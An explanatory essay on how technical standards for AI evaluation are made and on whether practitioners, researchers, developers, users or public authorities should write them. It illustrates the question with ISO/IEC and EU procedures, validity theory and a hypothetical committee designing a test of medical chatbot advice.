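# Who should set standards for evaluating and classifying AI: practitioners, researchers, developers and the public

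## How standards are made and who takes part

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to make, name, measure or do something, meant mostly for people who did not help write it. Committees have written standards for screw threads, paper sizes and electrical plugs, and they now write them for artificial intelligence. Such a committee may decide how a laboratory should test an AI model for dangerous abilities, which hazards count as serious, or what a company must do before it releases a product. Few outsiders know who the members are, but their decisions affect everyone who has to follow the standard or rely on a system that passed it. People therefore disagree about how many seats should go to practitioners, researchers, AI developers and the public.

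### Standards, classifications and tests

A standard is usually defined as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that supplies rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This definition comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same definition. A company's own safety policy does not meet it, even if all the company's competitors adopt the same policy.

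The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) uses the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD to illustrate standard-setting at its simplest, where the industry knows the subject and governments have little reason to step in. Manufacturers agreed on the Blu-ray format, so a film from one company plays on another company's machine.

A classification is an agreed set of named categories with rules for assigning cases to them. For film age ratings, for example, an examiner follows guidelines to decide which of a handful of labels a film gets. AI has no classification this settled. Ashley Casovan, in a 2025 column for the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI-governance professionals, calls the lack of a common classification of AI uses the most important obstacle to AI standards. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU's AI Act is one attempt,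 but Casovan wants a list that is independent of any one law. She also concedes that trying to capture every use of AI may be futile.

An evaluation standard is an agreed rule for what to test, how to test it and how to report the result. Parents rely on one whenever they buy a child's booster seat. The US federal standard for these seats runs to more than 18,000 words and, as the Ada Lovelace Institute notes, specifies the temperature at which testers must machine-wash the crash dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C). It is this detailed because two laboratories have to get the same result from the same seat.

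AI committees often have to decide what a test is for, which everyone already agrees on for booster seats. In its request for AI standards, for example, the European Commission asks for "representativeness" in datasets, and the institute asks whether that is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question. If it is partly moral, technical skill alone does not entitle anybody to settle it, so the choice of committee members matters much more than it did for discs.

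### How a voluntary document comes to bind

Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. NIST expects that most AI standards will depend on voluntary adoption and that regulators will require only some of them. But there are several ways a standard can remain formally voluntary while companies lose any real freedom to ignore it.

Law is the most direct route. A government can write a standard itself and make it binding, as the United States did with booster seats, or it can refer to one written by a private body. The US workplace-safety regulator often refers to standards from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that accredits American standards developers.

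The European Union has a more elaborate arrangement, in which product laws state requirements in general terms and the Commission asks the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to supply the technical detail. A standard they write at the Commission's request to support a law is called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the matching requirements of the law. This is known as a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may choose another route, but must then show by its own evidence that the product complies, which costs most firms more than following the standard.

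The EU cites about 3,400 CEN and CENELEC documents in support of its legislation, according to *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a report to the Commission led by the environmental group ECOS, with CEN and CENELEC among the contributors. That is roughly 13% of all European standards, and about 40% of the cited documents are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC publications. An international working group's choice can therefore acquire legal effect in Europe, although the group doesn't answer to European voters. Trade law has a similar effect, since members of the World Trade Organization have to use international standards as a basis for their technical regulations.

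A ministry can get suppliers to follow a standard without any statute by buying only from those that do. Auditors also need a text to check companies against, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, which sets objectives for how an organisation manages its AI. Customers can then ask to see a company's certificate. Firms have a further reason to comply because courts may treat a standard as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a company could meet every standard under the AI Act and still be held liable for discrimination.

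### One standard from proposal to publication

Suppose some people in Britain who test AI models for a living want an international standard for reporting test results. They would follow the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which sets out, for the first time, a single procedure for both ISO and IEC.

The evaluators cannot propose the standard themselves. A proposal must come from a national standards body, a committee or its secretariat, the management of ISO or IEC, or an outside organisation that the committee has already accepted as a close partner (a "category A liaison"). So the evaluators go to the British Standards Institution. If it agrees, it justifies the project on a form, provides a first draft or at least an outline, and nominates a project leader. The committee's active member countries, known as P-members, then vote, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must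 approve. At least four of the approving countries must also promise to provide experts, or at least five countries if the committee has 17 or more P-members. A vote against the proposal counts only if it comes with a written reason.

Next, a working group writes the draft. Countries and liaison organisations appoint its experts individually, and ISO/IEC ask those from P-members and category A liaisons to act in a personal capacity, not as official representatives. The group takes no votes, and ISO's guide for delegates (2020) describes its decisions as always made by consensus. An outsider with useful knowledge may attend at most two meetings as a guest before needing an appointment. Joining the working group is probably the best way to shape a test, because later participants mostly react to existing wording.

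When the experts agree, the draft goes to the national bodies on the committee for comment, for eight weeks by default and 16 at most. The committee's chair can skip this stage if saving time seems worth the risk. The next stage is the enquiry, in which every national body may vote, including those not on the committee. Many national bodies also invite public comments at this stage, so a hospital or a charity can comment without joining a committee or a national body. ISO (2025) gave the threshold for approval as at least 75% of the member bodies casting a vote, both at the enquiry and for the final draft. The organisations then publish the standard.

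ISO/IEC automatically cancel a standards project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though a committee may ask for one extension of up to a year. Three years is a long time to spend on a reporting format for AI models, because developers replace the models several times in that period.

#### What consensus means

ISO and IEC describe the result as consensus, which their Guide 2 defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also seek to take all parties' views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note to the definition adds that consensus need not imply unanimity.

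If 40 countries vote on a draft, ten can oppose it and the draft still passes. Somebody has to judge which objections are substantial and which part of the interests is important. Under the Directives, the chair takes the decisions at the comment and enquiry stages. ISO/IEC also warn committees not to assume that a liaison organisation is in sustained opposition because it declines to give its full backing. A consumer group may therefore reject a text outright without blocking it, if the committee concludes that its objection does not amount to sustained opposition.

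### Who gets a seat, and who pays for it

Most people join an ISO or IEC working group through their country's national body, which runs a "mirror committee" that follows the international one, debates the national position and picks experts to send. ECOS says that in Europe these committees are open to all interested parties. According to ISO's membership manual, around 100,000 experts work in more than 3,000 technical bodies, and they come from industry and commerce, government, consumers, labour organisations, and academic and research bodies. ISO's wider list of stakeholder categories also includes non-governmental organisations and businesses that apply standards, such as testing laboratories and certifiers.

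The categories are very unequal in size. ECOS cites an internal ISO assessment from 2024 in which consumer interests made up less than 1% of stakeholders on record in technical bodies. That figure covers all subjects, so the share in AI could differ, but it would have to be far higher for consumers to have much influence.

An international association can apply for liaison status instead of taking the national route, but the conditions are strict. For category A, it must be a non-profit legal entity with members worldwide or across a broad region, and two-thirds of the P-members voting must accept it. It may then comment, propose projects and send experts, but it cannot vote. ECOS reports that some ISO and IEC committees have rejected applications from the European trade-union confederation, the European small-business association and ECOS itself. ECOS is a party to this complaint, so its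 account is not neutral, though CEN and CENELEC helped to write the report.

Money probably affects who takes part more than any of these rules do. National bodies' dues fund most of the work of the Geneva offices, but whoever sends an expert pays for that expert's time and travel. ECOS explain that companies usually pay because a favourable technical reference helps them sell products. A trade union or patients' group has no sales from which to recover the expense, so it takes part only if somebody funds it. Newcomers may also have to pay membership fees, and hundreds of pounds to read a finished standard.

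#### Three ways to balance a committee

ISO and IEC limit influence by country. Each country has one vote, and a committee may cap the number of experts that any one country sends to a working group. National bodies are responsible for balancing different groups of participants, and they have a duty to take account of all relevant interests in their countries. ISO and IEC set no quotas for these groups, so a working group could consist entirely of company engineers from 12 countries.

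ANSI tries to balance standards committees by interest category. Under its *Essential Requirements*, which ANSI (2026) confirmed in February remain in effect unchanged, each standards developer should consider at least three categories: producers, users and general interest. By ANSI's criteria, no single category should hold more than one-third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. A safety committee with 15 seats should therefore have at most five producers. A committee that exceeds the limit has to seek out members from underrepresented categories, but it does not automatically lose its standing. ANSI can also approve a different formula for balance.

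Standards developers can add categories of participants to suit the subject. ANSI's *Standards Action* (2026) announced a project on case files in forensic anthropology with separate categories for academics and researchers, criminal justice, producers, government users, non-government users and general interest. Researchers can be counted under these categories, but practitioners have no category of their own. An anthropologist who examines remains for a county would presumably be classed as a government user, along with officials who only read the reports.

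The EU names organisations to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms in standard-setting. Under EU Regulation 1025/2012, these organisations have a right to join CEN and CENELEC committees and working groups, with EU funding. They can also issue a formal opinion on a draft when the national bodies vote, but they have no vote themselves. They lose the right to give an opinion when the drafting moves to ISO or IEC.

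### Practitioners, researchers and the rest

None of these schemes quite matches the groups in the dispute over AI. The groups are easier to place using one example, a standard for testing an AI system that sorts emergency patients by urgency.

| Group | Who belongs to it | In the emergency-room case |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | Someone whose regular work the standard describes or governs | The evaluator who runs the tests |
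| Researcher | Someone who studies the matter and whose career depends mainly on publication | A professor who studies errors in triage |
| Developer | A company, or its employee, that builds the systems to which the standard will apply | The firm that sells the system |
| User | Someone who uses the AI system | The nurse who reads its ranking |
| Affected person | Someone about whom the system decides or whom it can harm | The patient in the waiting room |
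| Public authority | A government body that regulates, buys or enforces | The medical-device regulator |

A theorist is a researcher who builds general frameworks. The professor in the table might be a theorist or might spend every week counting errors in hospital records, and people who complain about "academics" often don't distinguish the two. People affected by a system are also not always its users. The patient, for example, never uses the system and may not know it exists.

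"Practitioner" is the hardest of these terms to define, because its meaning depends on whose work the standard governs. In a standard for running and reporting tests, the practitioner is the person who tests models. In a standard for documenting training data, it is the engineer who builds the datasets, and in an audit standard, it is the auditor. If a standard prescribes how hospital staff should check an AI system's advice, the nurse in the table is a practitioner as well as a user. US policy documents often avoid the problem by using a broader term, "AI actor", which NIST applies to any person or organisation that performs one of a long list of tasks in an AI system's life. The term suits a risk framework, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a committee has too many of one kind of person.

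The same person can also fit several rows. An evaluator at an AI company who publishes conference papers is a practitioner, a researcher and a developer's employee, and the company could truthfully present her as any of the three. Under ANSI's scheme, somebody has to pick one category for her, and the choice may decide whether the committee counts as balanced. This overlap also makes it hard to assess the charge that standards bodies drift toward academic theorists, because a committee can look academic or industrial depending on whether one counts its members' job titles, employers or daily work.

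### The bodies that write AI standards

There is no shortage of documents. The IAPP column reports 420 relevant standards in a Canadian database and more than 500 in a British one, though both counts include privacy, data and security standards that committees wrote for other purposes. Most of the AI work comes from a few places:

- **ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42** is the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, where countries vote; it produced ISO/IEC 42001.
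- **CEN-CENELEC JTC 21** is the European committee that writes standards to support the AI Act.
- **NIST** is a US government agency that publishes voluntary guidance, notably the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, and can develop American National Standards under ANSI's rules, as NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) set out.
- **IEEE** is an engineers' professional association with a broader membership than ISO's, and its AI standards sometimes complement ISO and IEC's and sometimes compete with them.
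- **ITU** is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, which EU law recognises as an international standards body alongside ISO and IEC.
- **Industry consortia** are groups that set their own membership terms and publish their own specifications or tests, such as MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks.

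## The case for practitioners and the case for researchers

Suppose a committee writing a test of whether a chatbot gives the public safe medical advice has one seat left. One candidate is a nurse who has spent fifteen years on a telephone advice line. The other is a researcher who studies how to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly. A sensible committee would probably add a seat and include both, but the two will disagree about the test, and then it matters what each knows that the other doesn't.

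The nurse and the evaluator who will run the test are both practitioners here. The nurse's job is to judge how urgent strangers' problems are from their own accounts, while the evaluator may never have met a patient.

### What practitioners know

People learn much of any skilled job by doing it, and find much of that knowledge hard to write down. An experienced nurse may notice a caller pausing for breath between words before he mentions any trouble breathing. She can tell a committee to listen for pauses, but she can't list everything she listens for, so the committee won't get all her knowledge from her employer's manual.

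Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, offer a way to decide what such knowledge entitles people to. They are sociologists who study scientists, and they began with their own experience. A sociologist arrives in a physics laboratory with no expertise. In time he may acquire "interactional expertise", enough to hold an interesting conversation with the physicists and analyse what they do. "Contributory expertise" is enough to contribute to the science itself. A book review in American Scientist describes interactional expertise as the ability to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk". The prototype is Collins, who can discuss gravitational waves with physicists but can't perform their experiments or work through the mathematics.

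Collins and Evans take their main example from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how their sheep lived and how rainwater moved across the fells, and they had farmed for decades near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers had contributory expertise, which in some respects exceeded that of the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take advice from them.

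The farmers did not have to learn radiation physics for their knowledge to be useful. Collins and Evans argue that only one side needs interactional expertise in the other's field, and that this side must take responsibility for combining what both know. The other side should have a representative who understands enough of both fields to check that this is done honestly. In the chatbot case, the nurse does not need to learn statistics if the researcher learns enough about telephone nursing to ask her good questions.

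This helps practitioners less than they might hope, because a researcher who has spent a year with the nurses might bring enough of their knowledge to the committee that it wouldn't need a nurse. Practitioners can reply that someone who discusses the work but doesn't do it will describe it as it was on their last visit, and won't know what they missed. This reply is strong for work that changes quickly, such as work with chatbots, but weaker for settled work.

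Collins and Evans also deny that experience proves expertise. A person can have decades of experience of lying in bed in the morning without being an expert at it, because anybody could do it as well without practice. They class scientists with ordinary citizens on any subject outside their own specialism. On their view, a professor of machine learning has no more authority than a bus driver on how to handle a caller with chest pain.

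Practitioners also find out which categories don't work in practice. If the draft test sorted a chatbot's answers into "advises self-care" and "advises medical help", the second category would cover both calling an ambulance now and booking an appointment for next week, and a nurse would quickly object to it. Cleofas argues in *Nursing Organisations and AI Governance* that nurses are often the first to see what a technology does in practice, including what fails and what adds to the workload. He does not measure how often this happens, but the claim is plausible because nurses work so closely with patients.

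Cleofas also lists what nurses have at stake in healthcare AI, including their autonomy and job security. A nurse on the committee may therefore be defending her profession when she says she is defending patients, and she may not be able to tell the difference herself. Collins and Evans would say that her knowledge of callers gives her a claim to help write the technical content, while her interest in keeping her job gives her the same political claim as any other stakeholder. This distinction is harder to apply in a committee, where the same person makes both claims, often in one sentence.

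### Whether people follow a standard they helped to write

A second argument for including practitioners is that they have to apply the standards. If they think a standard is foolish, they can ignore it, or fill in the forms and carry on as before. Most AI standards will probably depend on voluntary adoption, so a committee that loses the support of the people who run the tests may publish a standard that nobody uses.

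Doctors do ignore standards. *'Overhaul Medicare and perhaps train us better'* is an interview study of family doctors' views on a care standard for low back pain. Most of the doctors said they followed no particular guideline for such patients, and only one had read the standard. Some thought it would suit medical students and junior doctors. Overall, they seemed to believe they already met it most of the time.

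These doctors don't support the practitioners' case well. Nearly all of them had never opened the standard, so they hadn't rejected it for getting their work wrong. They were confident in their own habits, and a committee that included several of them might have written those habits into the standard. Their habits may be good, but doctors who haven't read the standard can't know whether they meet it.

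The argument also assumes that taking part makes people more willing to comply. *Does a joint development and dissemination of multidisciplinary guidelines improve prescribing behaviour* (Martens, Winkens and colleagues, 2006) tested this in the Netherlands. A committee of specialists, pharmacists and family doctors drafted guidelines on prescribing. The researchers then randomly chose 27 of 53 other family doctors to invite to play a larger part in the drafting, and used the remaining 26 as a comparison group. All 53 received the finished guidelines.

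Fewer than 10% of the invited doctors commented, and most of their comments were questions about the procedure. The invitation had no measurable effect on prescriptions for antibiotics or cholesterol drugs. The guideline recommended prescribing more of one group of asthma drugs, but prescriptions for them fell by nine per 1,000 patients among the invited doctors and by one among the others.

This result weakens the adoption argument but doesn't refute it. Martens and colleagues calculated afterwards that their study had a statistical power of only 40%, so it could detect only large differences. More importantly, hardly anyone took part, so the trial tested a posted invitation and provides little evidence about real participation. The researchers later tried feedback meetings and found them more convincing, but they report no figures. The result is still relevant to standards bodies, because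 sending out a finished draft for public comment gives practitioners about as much involvement as these doctors had.

The arguments from knowledge and adoption both support giving a seat to a nurse who records diagnoses, because the nurse knows the patients and applies the classification. With AI, the two arguments can support different people. In the chatbot test, the nurse has the knowledge, but the evaluator has to follow the standard. A committee that appoints the evaluator to secure adoption may still know nothing about callers, and if it appoints the nurse instead, it may write a test that no laboratory can run.

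### Why researchers distrust familiar categories

The case for researchers starts from the possibility that experienced people share a category, use it every day and are still wrong about what it captures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of this problem. Cronbach and Meehl had both served on an American Psychological Association committee that set out what test publishers should investigate before publication. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. They held that psychologists must investigate it whenever there is no entirely adequate criterion for that quality.

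An experienced practitioner's opinion is the obvious standard for checking a test, but it can be as fallible as the test itself. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a drawing test detects "compulsive rigidity" by recording whether patients count the dots in one figure. He compares the results with a psychiatrist's ratings and finds a patient who did not count the dots but was rated as rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the patient seemed easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, which tipped the balance. Straightening a blotter may be no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so without further evidence there is no reason to trust the psychiatrist's rating over the test.

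A better measure can eventually become more trusted than the judgement people first used to check it. People first accepted the thermometer because its readings roughly matched their sense of which objects felt hotter. They came to trust it over touch because different observers agreed on the readings, similar samples gave nearly the same melting points, and physicists later developed a theory that explained why mercury expands.

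Cronbach and Meehl say the same of intelligence tests, which psychologists first valued because the scores agreed with teachers' judgements. If a child scores 135 and three teachers complain that he is stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would keep the score and ask what is distorting the teachers' judgement. This seems overconfident, because the thermometer had a physical theory behind it and they name nothing comparable for the intelligence test. A researcher who wants to overrule a nurse needs more than a consistent score.

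They also explain how to gather the extra evidence. Suppose scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The test could measure proneness to anxiety or, equally, academic ambition, so the researcher checks what else the scores correlate with. They correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the web of relations that gives a quality its meaning. A test gains credibility as more of its predictions hold.

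Researchers can sometimes use correlations to set limits on how much of the variation in test scores reflects the trait the test is meant to measure. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a researcher is studying a supposed test of creativity and defines creativity as independent of knowledge. If the scores correlate 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of their reliable variation does not reflect creativity. If they correlate 0.60 with success on a relevant laboratory puzzle, a tentative minimum of 36% does. The true share is then between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but still more than anyone could learn by asking experienced teachers whether the test looks right.

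Researchers also argue that practitioners know their own setting better than they know the field as a whole. The Cumbrian farmers were experts on Cumbrian hills, but they could not have known from experience how fallout behaves in a Norwegian forest. The nurse knows the people who ring her line, but she never hears from the man who went to bed after a chatbot reassured him.

#### Do researchers follow their own advice?

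In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers test their measures in the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are. If psychologists have neglected this work in their own field, a committee setting standards for AI can't assume that appointing a researcher will get it done.

Reputation also interferes with setting standards. *Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology* (Kindel, 2022) studies an encounter between Cronbach, who chaired the association's committee, and Gordon Allport, a leading personality psychologist and former president of the association. An early draft of the committee's report criticised Allport's test of personal values for lacking evidence that its questions measured the values it named. Allport got hold of the draft and protested, and the criticism was removed.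 A prison-service psychologist in Ohio also objected to criticism of his test, but he saw the report only after publication. Cronbach conceded a minor error and left the text unchanged.

Meanwhile, the chief psychologist of Alabama's state hospitals wrote to the committee about a new printing of the Rorschach inkblots. His staff thought the changed colours and textures could alter what patients saw. Practitioners had spotted this question about validity by using the test, but the committee took no action.

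Cronbach and Meehl also concede that validation can only persuade people who already share roughly the same theory of the quality being tested. If one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second person that a test works can convince the first that it has failed. This supports the case for practitioners, because it means researchers can't settle the meaning of "safe" among themselves and then prove to nurses that a test measures it.

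### From psychological tests to AI

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have faced for decades. A quality such as "safe" or "demeaning" is abstract, people dispute its meaning, and no instrument measures it directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), prompted by similar worries, reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks.

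Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels. The first is the *background concept*, everything that people understand by, for example, text that demeans a social group. The second, the *systematized concept*, narrows this to an explicit definition that names what to look for, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The third level is the *measurement instruments*, such as instructions for the people who count these patterns and a rule for adding up the counts. Using the instruments on a set of chatbot outputs produces the fourth level, the *measurements*.

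They complain that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping define a stereotype only broadly, so the paid annotators had to decide for themselves what counts as one, including whether a true generalisation does. As a result, nobody can say exactly what the scores measure.

Wallach and colleagues want to separate the debate about how to define a concept from the debate about the instruments used to measure it, because many more people can join the first. Users, policymakers and members of the groups concerned can argue about what "demeaning" should include even if they can't read a scoring script. A disabled person might point out, for example, that the researchers' list omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Few researchers would think of that, and even careful statistical analysis of the original list wouldn't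 reveal it.

The separation is useful, but a committee could also use it to keep practitioners away from decisions that matter. Wallach and colleagues describe tests of whether a model repeats its training data. Somebody has to decide whether a passage counts as repeated at 30 tokens (chunks of text, each roughly a short word) or only at 50. That choice could affect a copyright dispute even though it looks technical, and a writer who attended only the meeting on definitions would miss it.

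Most of these researchers worked at Microsoft, which develops AI systems. They argue from examples and don't compare tests made with outside help to tests made without it. They also admit that a team can use their framework without consulting anyone else, though they advise against this for high-stakes uses. The framework therefore shows where a nurse could contribute but doesn't require the committee to invite her.

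In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick had already extended validity to include social values and the consequences of using a score. On this view, if a hospital closes its advice line because a chatbot passed a test, whether it was right to rely on the score depends partly on what happens to the callers. Researchers who accept this broader idea of validity can no longer claim that it is a purely technical matter on which they are the only experts.

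### Writing the chatbot test

The committee's easiest option is to reuse questions from doctors' licensing exams, which come with agreed answers. Research on medical language models often relies on these questions. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) used real clinical data to check popular medical benchmarks and reported significant gaps between what they measure and what they are meant to measure.

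One reason, which the nurse could probably have guessed, is that an exam question includes the facts that matter, while callers leave them out. So she proposes this case (invented, like the figures below). A woman with toothache asks how much paracetamol she can take in a day. She doesn't mention that she is also taking cold-and-flu sachets, because she doesn't know they contain paracetamol. A chatbot that states the correct maximum dose would pass the exam, but the woman might then take an overdose. The nurse wants to see whether the chatbot asks what else the woman is taking.

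The nurse adds a man who wants something for indigestion and mentions only in his third message that the pain has reached his jaw. She also adds a mother alone at midnight with three sleeping children and no car, because "go to hospital" is useless advice unless the chatbot helps her work out how. She suggests scoring each answer with the question she would ask a trainee: "Would you be happy to leave this caller with that answer?"

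The researcher likes the cases and rejects the scoring. He first asks what "safe" means, and after some argument they agree that an answer is safe if a person who follows it gets the right level of care in time and comes to no harm from the advice meanwhile. He then turns the nurse's single question into four:

1. Did the chatbot ask for any missing fact that would change its advice?
2. Did it treat the problem as at least as urgent as it was?
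3. Could any instruction injure someone who followed it to the letter?
4. Did it send anyone to urgent care who had no need to go?

He won't simply add up the answers, because a chatbot could then make up for a missed heart attack by handling three colds well. An answer that fails the second or third question fails overall. The fourth question gets its own score, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by sending everyone to hospital.

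Next, he checks whether nurses agree with one another. Two of them separately rate the same 100 answers using the original question, and each marks ten as unsafe. They give the same verdict on 84 answers, but only two answers are on both nurses' unsafe lists. If each had picked ten at random, they would have agreed on about 82, so on this evidence, whether a chatbot passes depends largely on which nurse rates it.

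He would also sample the cases from questions people actually put to chatbots. The nurse's cases are the ones she remembers, so they lean towards emergencies and people who telephone. He would add rare emergencies separately so that the test contains enough of them. He also checks whether answers score higher merely for being long and, if so, wants to correct for length. The nurse points out that asking a caller about her other medicines takes words, so a safe answer needs some of that length.

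### Where the nurse and the researcher disagree

So far, the nurse and the researcher have mostly improved each other's work. They disagree about what to do with the cases that still divide nurses even when they have the four questions. The researcher wants to drop these cases because a standard has to give the same result in two laboratories, and because a developer could otherwise look for lenient raters. The nurse says these are the calls that go wrong. If the committee drops them, the test will be more consistent but will reflect her job less accurately.

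She can cite Cronbach and Meehl, who warn that making a test's items agree more closely with one another may lower its validity. Asking the nurses why they disagreed would partly solve the problem. If one assumed that the mother had a neighbour who could help, the committee can add the neighbour to the case. But if the chatbot is supposed to find out about the neighbour, adding her gives away the answer. Some cases can't be fixed, and the committee must then choose between a less consistent test and a less realistic one.

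They also disagree about the format. The nurse wants whole conversations, with actors who hold back facts as callers do. The researcher would rather have thousands of single questions that a computer can score overnight. One good reason is that chatbots' rankings on a small test can be due to luck. A worse reason may be that a large automated comparison is easier to publish than sixty slow conversations. A theorist might also prefer a general scheme of harms to the nurse's untidy list because the scheme is neater. Critics have voiced a similar suspicion about the framework nurse theorists drew up for nursing diagnoses.

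The nurse would like every doubtful answer to end with advice to speak to a nurse. Safety may require this, but it would also keep the advice line busy, so her motives are open to question. The researcher's fourth question at least counts the people who are sent on unnecessarily. But the committee can't work out from that count how many wasted nights in a waiting room are worth accepting to avoid one missed heart attack. Neither the nurse nor the researcher has special expertise in that judgment, and callers have a better claim to make it because they are the ones harmed by both kinds of mistake.

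### What each side would have to show

Practitioners need to show that tests written without them are worse in use. It isn't enough to show that a test changes when they help write it, because any new contributor changes a test. Researchers likewise need to show that tests written without researchers are worse in use.

A fair comparison would give the same brief to several groups, some with nurses and some without, and have each write a test. Other people would then apply the tests to the same chatbots and compare the results with an outcome that none of the groups had chosen, such as how often people who followed a chatbot's advice later needed emergency treatment. If chatbots that later harmed people passed the tests written without nurses but failed the tests written with nurses, the result would support the argument from knowledge. If all the tests ranked the chatbots alike, including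 nurses would have changed the tests without improving them. The adoption argument needs a separate check of whether evaluators apply a test correctly, and keep using it, more often when evaluators helped write it.

Researchers would have the stronger case if tests written by nurses alone gave verdicts that varied with the rater or failed to predict harm, and if adding a researcher fixed this. Greater agreement between raters would be weak evidence on its own, since a committee can achieve it by removing every difficult case.

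The evidence so far falls well short of this. The Dutch trial had the right design for the adoption argument, but few doctors accepted the invitation. Collins and Evans make a good case that the government scientists should have listened to the farmers after Chernobyl, but nobody can test what would have happened if they had. The weaknesses of exam-based medical benchmarks show that a convenient test can miss what matters, but not whose absence is to blame, because a nurse who knows what callers leave out and a researcher who checks scores against clinical records could each have caught the problem.

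## The case for developers and the case for users and public authorities

The nurse and the researcher wrote their chatbot test without involving the company that makes the chatbot or the people who will ask it about their indigestion. Both groups could reasonably ask to join the committee, and so could the health ministry, which will have to answer for it if a chatbot passes the test and then harms people.

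### What developers know

Suppose the company sends an engineer. She points out that the chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the committee should run every case twenty times instead of once. The company also replaces the underlying model every few weeks, so a test result is of little use unless it names the version. Her most serious objection is that the committee plans to test the model alone, while the public will only use it in a product with a separate filter that detects any mention of chest pain and tells the person to call an ambulance.

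The feasibility argument for developers is that they know what their systems can do, what a test would cost and whether anyone could meet a given requirement. Without their help, lawmakers can write rules that sound impossible to meet. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required training data to be "free of errors", which no large dataset is. Veale notes in *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* that an explanatory paragraph elsewhere in the proposal tied this requirement to the system's intended purpose, but that commentators widely misread the rule. An engineer would probably have wanted the qualification in the rule itself.

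Developers also have to comply with the standard. The European Commission relied on this in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating how the Commission oversees Europe's AI standards. It argued that private companies are the main users of harmonised standards, because following one gives them legal certainty, and that turning a law into technical specifications takes industry expertise. It therefore considered a central role for industry reasonable. "Users" here means the companies that apply a standard, not the people who use AI systems, most of whom will never read one.

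The investigation began with a complaint from campaigners who had already criticized the influence of large technology companies, in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). They wanted the standards committee to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude anyone who provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it badly needs.

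That is a good reason not to ban company engineers, but it isn't an argument against the campaigners' further request that the engineers say who pays them. The Commission replied to that request that it holds no record of the members' affiliations, and that somebody would have to assess how publishing the groups' composition would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

Developers can also exaggerate how hard a test is to run. When the engineer says that sixty conversations with actors are impossible, she may mean that they would delay the launch by a month. The nurse can't tell the difference. A rival company's engineer could, but he wants cheap tests too. The committee can ask both engineers for figures, though it will still have to trust them to some extent.

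People who must obey a rule have a stronger claim to help set some parts of it than others. A restaurant owner should certainly have a say in whether a kitchen can keep food at a given temperature, but it is less clear why he should have a say in how many illnesses among customers are acceptable.

A technically sound standard may still suit a different purpose from the law's. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 couldn't satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management, because the standard and the law have fundamentally different ideas of what "risk" means and what a management system is for. Developers and the people at risk can also draw opposite conclusions from the same technical fact. Veale warned that in many areas of accuracy and robustness, no methods were mature enough to rely on. A developer may conclude from this that the standard should require less, and a patient that nobody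 should be selling the system yet.

### What users know and what they have at stake

Users have practical knowledge that developers lack. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe the unpaid work that keeps new technology running, such as when people lose sleep while learning to live with a medical device, or healthcare workers make up for the shortcomings of new AI tools. A product's accuracy figures don't measure this work. In the chatbot's case, the mother with three sleeping children could tell the committee that she types with one hand and reads only the first two lines of an answer, so she would miss a warning in the fifth.

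Some people are affected by a system they never use. The patient in the emergency room can't report a mistake in a ranking he doesn't see, and he may know nothing useful about the software. But if the software ranks him too low, he is the one who gets worse in the waiting room. Under the argument from affected interests, this entitles him to a say in the standards even if he can't improve the test.

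His claim is strongest where a committee has to choose between values. Veale found many such choices in the AI Act proposal. Should a company look only for risks to individuals, or also for risks to groups? Does a system cause harm when it stereotypes people, or only when someone loses a loan or a job because of it? If a system is 80% confident in its output, should the person relying on it see a red warning? Veale thinks a standards body that answers this last question is making a heavily value-laden decision, but that if it leaves the answer to companies, it has hardly written a standard.

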